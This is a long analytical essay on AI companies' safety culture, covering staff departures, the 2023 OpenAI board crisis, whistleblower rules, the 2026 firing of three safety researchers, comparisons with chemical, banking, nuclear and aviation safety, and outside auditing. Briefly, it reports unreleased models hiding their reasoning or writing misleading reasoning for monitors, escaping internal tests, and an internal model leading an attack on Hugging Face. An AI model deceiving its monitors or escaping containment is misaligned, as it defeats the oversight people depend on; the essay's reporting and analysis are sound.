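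Companies publish almost nothing about what happens to safety teams and staff who object, so outsiders have to rely on scattered evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on artificial general intelligence safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. At an assumed normal departure rate of 15% a year, a group of 30 would lose four or five people. Kokotajlo is a critic and was estimating, but his figures would have to be very wrong for the losses to be normal.

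Schulman was among those who left that August, after about three months in charge of alignment. Like Leike, he went to Anthropic, where he wanted to concentrate on alignment. But he wrote that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in that research and that lack of support wasn't why he was leaving. His account is hard to reconcile with Leike's. Perhaps the closure improved support for the research, or perhaps Schulman found it easier to get what he needed because he was a co-founder.

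OpenAI later rebuilt at least part of the work. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by three of its former researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes jobs at the company monitoring models' written reasoning, testing their alignment and building safety cases. The work probably shrank in 2024 and later grew again under other names. That would still be a poor result for a four-year project, since each new group has to win its own budget and allies.

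### What blocks safety staff

Interviews with AI ethics workers suggest that reorganisations do lasting damage. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues interviewed some two dozen technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into products. Because of frequent reorganisations, these workers lost the contacts and knowledge they relied on. They also struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems were hard to measure.

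That last finding matters because many of them had little formal authority. They had to persuade one product team at a time, often through personal relationships, so a reorganisation could undo a year of persuasion even if nobody lost a job. Raising a concern was also personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

Bogdana Rakova and colleagues had found similar obstacles when they interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Companies often acted only after bad press or under pressure from regulators. Practitioners had more influence when senior leaders supported them and when they could connect their work to product teams' existing goals. Safety staff can therefore get a fix made by presenting it as a quality improvement, but this works badly when the fix makes the product slower or less popular.

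Ordinary engineers face some of the same limits. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work in software and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power* (2023). Many had recognised an ethical problem but lacked the power to solve it, so training them to notice such problems would have helped little. Some couldn't risk losing an income or a visa.

These studies used small samples of people willing to talk and mostly covered problems such as bias, privacy and surveillance. They can't show how often safety staff fail. They also describe workers with much less bargaining power than today's leading AI researchers have.

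### What gives researchers influence

The best AI researchers are extremely scarce, and companies have offered a few of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These researchers can also criticise their employers on social media more than most companies would tolerate. An OpenAI investor told Curi (*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, 2026) that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep them.

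OpenAI employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a Californian bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was good but that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately decided its positions. Political backlash was also growing, so executives might have changed course without pressure from staff.

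None of these examples involves holding back a model. Delaying a launch loses the company money and may reduce the value of the researchers' own shares, whereas dropping a donation saves the company money.

### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used this kind of bargaining power against the company's nonprofit board, which had formal control of the business and no duty to maximise profit. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

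By Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered Altman a job leading a new AI research group and, according to the letter, would hire everyone else too. This made the threat believable, because the employees could leave together and continue much the same work. The board would have been left with about 25 people, too few to run the company. Altman was back by Wednesday, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

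Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Investors were about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the deal at risk. If the company had collapsed, employees could have lost most of the money they expected from the sale.

The letter demanding Altman's return is weaker evidence of staff loyalty than its 97% signature rate suggests. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. Refusing to sign also became harder as more colleagues signed. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed it too. The board made things worse by never giving staff a detailed explanation for the removal.

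It is also unclear how much of the dispute was about safety. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, had denied that the board removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, and a law firm's investigation concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal.

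Whatever the cause, the episode makes the formal powers of OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee look less secure. The committee can halt a release, but in practice it would need enough employees to accept the decision, including many who own shares. Halting one release is much less drastic than dismissing a popular chief executive, so staff would probably resist it less, and a committee that explained its decision well might win them over.

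Staff have also pushed for caution. In 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to slow AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading labs. That is a large minority for a public petition against the signatories' own commercial interests, but far smaller than the 97% who defeated the board.

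### The price of speaking after leaving

An employee who can't change a decision from inside can resign and speak publicly. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Vox reported that the promise had no end date, that departing employees weren't allowed to reveal it existed, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

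Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, though he couldn't have known that he would keep his shares. They were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI let him keep them after the terms became public.

Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions, and critics accused him of lying. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out, so the lack of criticism from people who left before May 2024 is very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

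The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers. Kokotajlo told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that several OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

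Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case isn't about AI safety, but it could deter AI researchers at Meta from criticizing the company.

### Going to a regulator

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees who report dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

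The law protects only "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who discovers a danger may not qualify. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An OpenAI tester who had wanted to report GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 would have struggled to show that it met this definition. The law protects reports to the authorities and inside the company, but not to journalists or outside researchers. Other whistleblower laws may fill some of these gaps, though an employee would probably need a lawyer to work out whether they apply.

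A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety policy. Employees can use the policy in a way outsiders can't, because they can see whether the company ran a test it promised. But they have less to report if the company promises less.

### What companies promise to whistleblowers

The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing rules on 29 criteria, such as whether people can report anonymously and who investigates. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, and the other four companies scored 0.5 or lower. The institute gave zero wherever it found no information, so a low score can mean either bad rules or unpublished ones.

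OpenAI's survey answers are fairly reassuring about reports made inside the company. OpenAI says investigators can look into senior managers without anyone's permission and acknowledge a report within seven days. However, when asked which concerns its policy explicitly covers, OpenAI didn't tick the box for misleading outsiders about a model's abilities. It also didn't list former employees among the people the policy protects.

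OpenAI's answer about speaking to outsiders is harder to accept. When the institute asked whether the policy protected employees who went to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels failed, OpenAI chose "Full", the strongest answer available. But in its explanatory note OpenAI mentions only government agencies that enforce laws, and elsewhere in the survey it says its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures. The institute gave OpenAI five out of ten for protecting disclosures to the media.

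All nine companies scored zero for checking whether retaliation occurs in the year after an investigation, and zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year, so such tracking is feasible.

A written policy can reveal little about a company's culture. Meta, for example, scores only one point below Anthropic, even though it is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

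### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). The three, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had recently criticised the industry or OpenAI in public. Balesni had written that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

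They had also worked on the company's most sensitive safety problems. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also took part in the investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and denied being the source of a news story about security concerns over a new model. They said senior executives and board members knew about their contacts with outsiders, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

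OpenAI replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). It hasn't said publicly what the breach was. It may have good reasons, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit, but without that information nobody outside the company can check its account.

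Both sides could be partly right. A company guarding dangerous models has to punish serious leaks, and safety researchers can leak like anyone else. It would help to know whether a written rule banned what the three did, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same. The Safety and Security Committee could investigate both questions and publish its conclusion without revealing confidential details.

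The dismissals can discourage dissent even if OpenAI was right. Colleagues who had also been sharing work with outside researchers don't know which act led to the dismissals, so their safest course is to share nothing. Korbak and colleagues wrote that this had already made people afraid to speak. thezvi observed that current OpenAI staff had not commented on the dismissals. Their silence is striking because the company's researchers usually argue in public, although lawyers may have told them not to comment.

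OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination, which she denied. Outsiders can't tell whether the stated reason was the real one in either case, but employees deciding whether to object will notice both.

### Models that staff fear to release

Some employees have spoken to the press, mostly anonymously. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely.

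The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

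OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. Anthropic also said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports that point, since the model that led it was never meant for customers.

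Two dozen sources is a lot for an article like this, and their account fits what both companies have published about their models escaping from tests. But the sources include people outside the companies, and the article doesn't give the number of employees who share their view. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. So the article is good evidence of a serious internal dispute, but not of what most staff believe.

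Neither company had released the models in question, so these employees weren't describing an override. The article may have made an override harder. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to put off action until next year. If either company now releases one of these models and it causes harm, the company's executives will find it hard to claim that they weren't warned.

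### Do departures prove failure?

Critics often treat a resignation as proof that a company's safety culture has failed, and some resignations support that view. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a key member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned later that month and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous.

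But people leave for many reasons, often several at once. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher left in February 2026 partly to write poetry. Others get a better offer. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, so the industry didn't lose a safety researcher.

Defenders of the companies reply that open dissent is healthy, because people complain openly only where they feel safe. This argument has some merit. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there, which frightened employees wouldn't do.

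A lack of public complaints does not prove that a company has a healthy culture. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing disputes at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, yet these three had some of the weakest whistleblowing rules of the nine companies. They would rank near the top if companies were judged by how few public complaints they had.

Permission to complain doesn't make anyone safer by itself. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack emailed top executives and got an answer, but the tests went ahead. Korbak praised his freedom to criticise OpenAI shortly before it dismissed him. What later happens to the person who objected, and to the decision they wanted to change, is much better evidence than the objection itself.

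Companies could publish that evidence without naming anyone, by reporting how many safety objections staff raised in a year, how many changed a decision, and how many of the objectors were still employed 12 months later. The Future of Life Institute also recommends surveying staff anonymously, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company that ran the survey every year could see whether that share fell after it closed a team or dismissed a critic.

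## What does the record of other industries show?

Factories, banks and chemical plants have had far more accidents and losses than AI companies have had releases. Researchers can compare thousands of workplaces with better and worse safeguards, and sometimes measure the safeguards before accidents happen.

### Safety climate and injuries

Researchers usually study safety culture by measuring "safety climate", which is how employees see their workplace's safety policies, procedures and practices. A survey might ask whether managers value safety and whether workers feel pressure to take shortcuts. Climate is narrower than culture because it leaves out habits that employees may not notice in themselves, but a survey can quantify it.

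*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of safety at work, in industries from mining to health care. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was only −0.14 when climate was measured by individual workers' opinions, but −0.39 when it was measured by the shared opinion of a group whose members mostly agreed. A correlation of 0 would mean that climate and accidents are unrelated, and −1 would mean that a better climate always goes with fewer accidents. A whole crew's distrust of its managers is probably better founded than one worker's, which may only reflect a tendency to worry.

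The link between a bad climate and injuries doesn't seem to come from workers who dislike their employer exaggerating both. Exaggeration should make the correlation stronger for injuries that workers reported themselves, but the group correlation was weaker for those (−0.21) than for injuries from medical or official records (−0.42). Only two samples used workers' own reports.

The timing of the survey is a bigger problem, because many studies compare safety climate with injuries that have already happened. Suppose two factories are equally dangerous, but a worker at one loses a finger in March through bad luck. If researchers survey both in April, workers at that factory will probably rate its safety lower. The researchers will then find more injuries at the factory with the worse safety climate, even though the climate didn't cause them.

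*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that surveyed workers before the injuries from studies that surveyed them afterwards. The last column of this table converts each correlation into the chance that a group (or worker) with a below-median climate has more injuries than the median; 50% would mean no link. The conversion assumes that climate and injuries both follow a bell curve. Injuries don't, so the percentages are rough.

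| What researchers compared with injuries | Sample | Correlation | Chance of above-median injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinions (Christian and colleagues) | 27,639 people | −0.14 | 54% |
| Group climate (Christian and colleagues) | 421 groups | −0.39 | 63% |
| Group climate, survey after the injuries (Beus and colleagues) | 251 groups | −0.29 | 59% |
| Group climate, survey before the injuries (Beus and colleagues) | 448 groups | −0.24 | 58% |

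Studies that survey workers before counting injuries are stronger evidence, because later injuries can't affect earlier answers. The correlation between answers and injuries is only slightly weaker in these studies, so the link isn't just a result of recent injuries making workers answer more negatively.

These studies still don't prove that a good climate prevents injuries. A machine without a guard could hurt someone before the survey, lower the site's score, and hurt someone else afterward. To rule this out, researchers would have to improve the climate at randomly chosen sites and leave the others alone.

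Beus and colleagues had only 11 samples in which the survey came before the injuries, and the results varied so much that safety climate and injuries may be unrelated in some workplaces. Poor records may also hide part of the link. The researchers cite a government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported, partly because employees fear punishment. That fear is probably most common where the safety climate is worst, so the most dangerous workplaces may look safer than they are.

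Of the subjects the surveys covered, management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries most reliably, with stronger commitment linked to fewer injuries (a correlation of −0.30). Groups of workers who rated their safety procedures highly later had slightly more injuries, though that result comes from four small samples and could easily be chance. It does fit the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had detailed release procedures beforehand but its executives put the schedule first.

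The surveys also predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so a company would need to repeat the surveys regularly.

Newer studies have added less evidence than their number suggests. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls climate a robust predictor of safety, but it cites earlier work for this, including the two analyses above. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* (Min, Jang and colleagues, 2024) studied Korean workers at a single point in time, so it can't separate the effect of climate on injuries from the effect of injuries on climate.

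### Risk managers at banks

Bank risk managers, like AI safety staff, have to tell colleagues who bring in money to stop. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks). A company scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was one of its five best-paid executives or its board's risk committee met often.

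The final version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in 2013, covers banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks that scored high on risk controls in 2006, before the financial crisis, owned fewer mortgage securities without government backing and had a lower risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. Banks with stronger risk managers had fewer bad loans during the crisis. Over the whole period, they also had lower "tail risk", a measure of how badly a bank does on its worst days, and earned more on their assets.

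Cautious banks may simply hire stronger risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this possibility by comparing each bank with itself in other years. A bank's permanent caution is the same in every year of the data, so it can't explain why the bank's risk fell after its score rose. They also allowed for reverse causation, as when a bank appoints a tougher risk officer after losing money. The 2013 version compares each bank's risk with its score from an earlier period.

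None of this removes the effect of a bank *becoming* more cautious. If a new chief executive appoints a powerful risk officer and decides to sell the bank's riskiest mortgages, the officer will look effective even if nobody consults them.

*Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance*, by Baugh, Ege and Yust, offers some support from a separate group of banks. It found that banks which disclosed a serious weakness in their internal controls between 2005 and 2017 later took more risks and were more likely to suffer large losses. But these banks may also have been badly run in other ways, which could explain the results.

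Appointing a risk officer because the law requires it may achieve less than appointing one voluntarily. American law later required large banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer, and *Causal impact of risk oversight function on bank risk* raises the possibility that banks complied but treated both as a nuisance. A law requiring every AI company to appoint a chief safety officer could have the same problem.

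Banks also have a better reason than AI companies to listen to their risk staff, because a bank loses its own money when a loan goes bad.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is closer to AI companies' voluntary safety policies, because much of the harm it tried to prevent fell on outsiders. The main American trade association started it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The public blamed the whole industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% in a decade.

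Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the results to the association, which required no outside check. The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it expelled no company for this in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility with others in the same line of business, adjusting for size.

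Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after the programme began. Either way, they found no sign that Responsible Care made its members improve faster.

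Yet the industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years. A typical member could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that the programme worked. People could spot this mistake only by comparing members with non-members, who were doing at least as well.

The study's main weakness is that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. They may also have had fewer easy improvements left to make.

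Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, the researchers used pressure from regulators over pollution as a factor that pushed companies into the programme without directly affecting accidents. By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%.

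When the researchers instead compared members' plants with similar plants belonging to non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the accident rate implied by the first estimate. The first estimate of 69% is too high if pressure over pollution also makes managers more careful about accidents, which seems fairly likely. The smaller figure could be wrong in either direction if members differed from non-members in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Even the smaller reduction would be useful, and the researchers estimate that it saved $180 million a year.

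Members did better on accidents than on pollution, possibly because an explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Voluntary programmes may work best where safety also protects the company. The two studies used different methods and covered different periods, so this is only a guess.

### Inspectors with a regulator behind them

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear power companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects its members' plants with teams that include staff from other companies. A powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also backs INPO. By the time of their study, INPO had twice shown its findings about a member to the Commission, which then inspected for itself and in one case ordered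 a shutdown.

INPO seldom needed to do this, because plant managers knew that it could if they ignored its inspectors. Joseph Rees, who published a book about INPO in 1994, called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care because every American nuclear power company joined INPO, leaving no non-members to compare them with. The Commission was also tightening its own rules over the same years. Nuclear companies competed less with one another than chemical companies did, so a plant that closed for a month of repairs was less likely to lose customers to a rival.

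Ordinary workplaces provide a larger sample. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* combines 12 publications on government inspections and finds that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than uninspected ones. Results varied widely between studies, and the reduction was only 11% in the two newest. Inspectors may also visit workplaces that have just had an unusually bad year, some of which would have improved anyway.

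The chemical industry eventually strengthened Responsible Care. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme made independent certification compulsory for all members in 2005. Andrew King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that the industry also designed a system for disciplining members who broke the rules, and that the changes seem to have helped. King says his own research helped bring about the reforms, so he may be inclined to see them as a success.

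### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator is much less useful if it depends on the company to check itself. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) describes two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed all 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and all 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

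The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. For much of this work it relied on Boeing employees, whom it had authorised to act on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, criticises this arrangement as a conflict of interest. The investigators found that some of these employees knew about problems and didn't tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had experienced potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

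Boeing was in a hurry because its rival Airbus was already selling a more fuel-efficient aircraft. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required it. That gave Boeing a reason to play down any new system that pilots might need to practise with, including MCAS.

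People inside Boeing noticed the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. According to a summary of the committee's findings in the trade publication AirInsight (2020), Boeing either dismissed such concerns or dealt with them inadequately. As when two employees emailed OpenAI's executives, the company detected the problem and failed to act on it.

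The delay would have been much cheaper than the disaster. The Southwest discount would have cost Boeing $100 million for every 100 aircraft, while the crashes and the grounding that followed cost it billions (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Boeing therefore had a strong financial reason to be careful, but it wasn't enough. The discount and the sales lost to Airbus were certain and immediate, while the crashes were only a possibility.

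This single case can't show how often delegation fails. Investigators studied it because it ended in disaster, and the FAA also delegated work to company employees on many aircraft that never crashed for such a reason. Indonesia's official investigation of the Lion Air crash also blamed a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance, so Boeing wasn't responsible for everything that went wrong.

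### What carries over to AI

The safety-climate studies mostly count injuries to individual workers, such as cuts and falls. A company that prevents these won't necessarily prevent disasters. Elliott et al. (2007), who studied American chemical plants, stress the need to distinguish a safety system's effect on everyday events from any effect on catastrophic failures.

In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions.

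An AI company could make the same mistake with flattering or inaccurate answers, which are common enough to count. Reducing them is worthwhile, but it has little to do with whether a sandbox can contain an agent that is trying to reach the internet. The finding about managers' commitment is more likely to carry over, because the same executives decide how much time and money to spend on both problems.

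AI safety staff also have fewer settled standards. A nuclear inspector can compare a valve's maintenance record with a schedule that engineers have refined over decades, and doesn't have to persuade anyone that an overdue valve matters. A tester who finds that a model sometimes ignores its instructions has no comparable standard to cite. An AI safety team therefore probably needs more authority than a power plant's inspectors do. Settled standards can be wrong too, as the four-second assumption was, but a tester can at least try to disprove an assumption that is written down.

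AI companies in the United States have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a reactor after a bad inspection. Their own version of INPO could spread good methods and embarrass the worst performers, but it would have no such regulator to turn to when a member ignored it. Its members would also compete much harder with one another than nuclear companies did.

For now, AI companies' safety policies are more like Responsible Care in the 1990s, because the companies mostly set their own limits and judge their own progress. However, California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own published policy. Joining a voluntary AI safety scheme would still be poor evidence that a company is careful, since the companies with the worst records may gain the most from it.

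## Can outsiders check what internal safety teams do?

To check whether an AI company really held back a dangerous model, outsiders would need records of that specific decision, which companies rarely publish. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can ask for a plant's maintenance records to check whether it looks after its valves.

Four dated documents would settle most of the doubt about what a safety team did. A release plan shows that the company had planned a release it could hold back. The tester's original finding shows what the company knew before anyone softened the finding for a more senior reader. The safety team's recommendation shows what the team asked for, and a note of the decision shows who made it and why.

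Outsiders can easily overlook what a safety team recommended. A two-week delay to a model looks the same from outside whether the team asked for two weeks and got them, or asked for three months and managers mostly overruled it.

With all four documents, a reader could answer the first three of the five questions for judging a claimed prevention, and partly answer the fourth, which is about cost. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the public has only the planned launch month, a short description of the faults and the decision to cancel. Without the full test results or any recommendation from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, outsiders can't tell whether safety staff had to argue for the cancellation.

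Companies have good reasons to keep some of their safety documents private. A detailed finding about hacking, for example, can also serve as instructions for an attack. Outside checking therefore depends heavily on whether someone independent can read the documents on the public's behalf.

### Internal audit

An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work, and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Listed companies and banks have had such departments for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies need them too. Outside testers mostly examine models. Weak access controls, poor oversight and flawed procedures can also cause a disaster, but there is little evidence that anyone independent checks for them.

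An internal auditor could work at three levels: the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and security) and the company's governance. Governance covers which steps in a release need approval, how warnings reach the company's leaders, and what controls exist on overrides. This level is the cheapest to audit, and its conclusions stay valid longest because committees change less often than models. An audit of a model's filters can go out of date as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak.

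Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days. An auditor who visited once a year would therefore be reviewing roughly three releases at a time, most of them long finished.

The company pays for internal audit, whether its own employees, an outside firm or both do the work. The head of audit proposes a work plan and the board approves it. Internal auditors should in principle have unrestricted access to information, which no outside assessor has. If an internal auditor had seen the two employees' emails about monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face, the auditor could have taken the emails straight to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

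Internal auditors can't halt anything themselves, and the public may never see their reports. Internal audit mainly helps directors who want to know what their executives are doing. Companies that sign the European code of practice must make someone responsible for checking their risk management and must report the results to the board, but they can decide how to do this.

### The case for outside auditors

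Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, wants outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information can't settle whether a company is safe, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and most people couldn't interpret them anyway. Other industries deal with this by letting auditors read confidential information and publish a conclusion. Governments could also do this, but may lack the staff and speed to do it alone.

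The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and the models that only its employees use. Testing a model alone can miss failures in the organisation, such as the poor monitoring behind the attack on Hugging Face.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would get more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

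The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, nonprofit or research organisations that assess AI companies and would get more work if auditing became more common. These staff also know better than most people how much companies keep from assessors.

### From testing models to reading documents

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its account of its external testing. These testers learn what a model can do but not necessarily what executives did with the results, so they can't say much about whether the safety team changed a decision.

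Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports go a little further. The company's policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one. Anthropic has invited more reviews than it has to. For a 2025 pilot, it gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that rested on evidence readers couldn't see. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report.

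A reviewer of a Risk Report checks whether the company's written argument is sound. That is useful, but the reports come out months apart, and customers may already have the model by the time a reviewer reads about it.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" in October 2026 and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, and wants to close the gap between what they and its own staff know about its systems.

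According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or practices, but it can insist on redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

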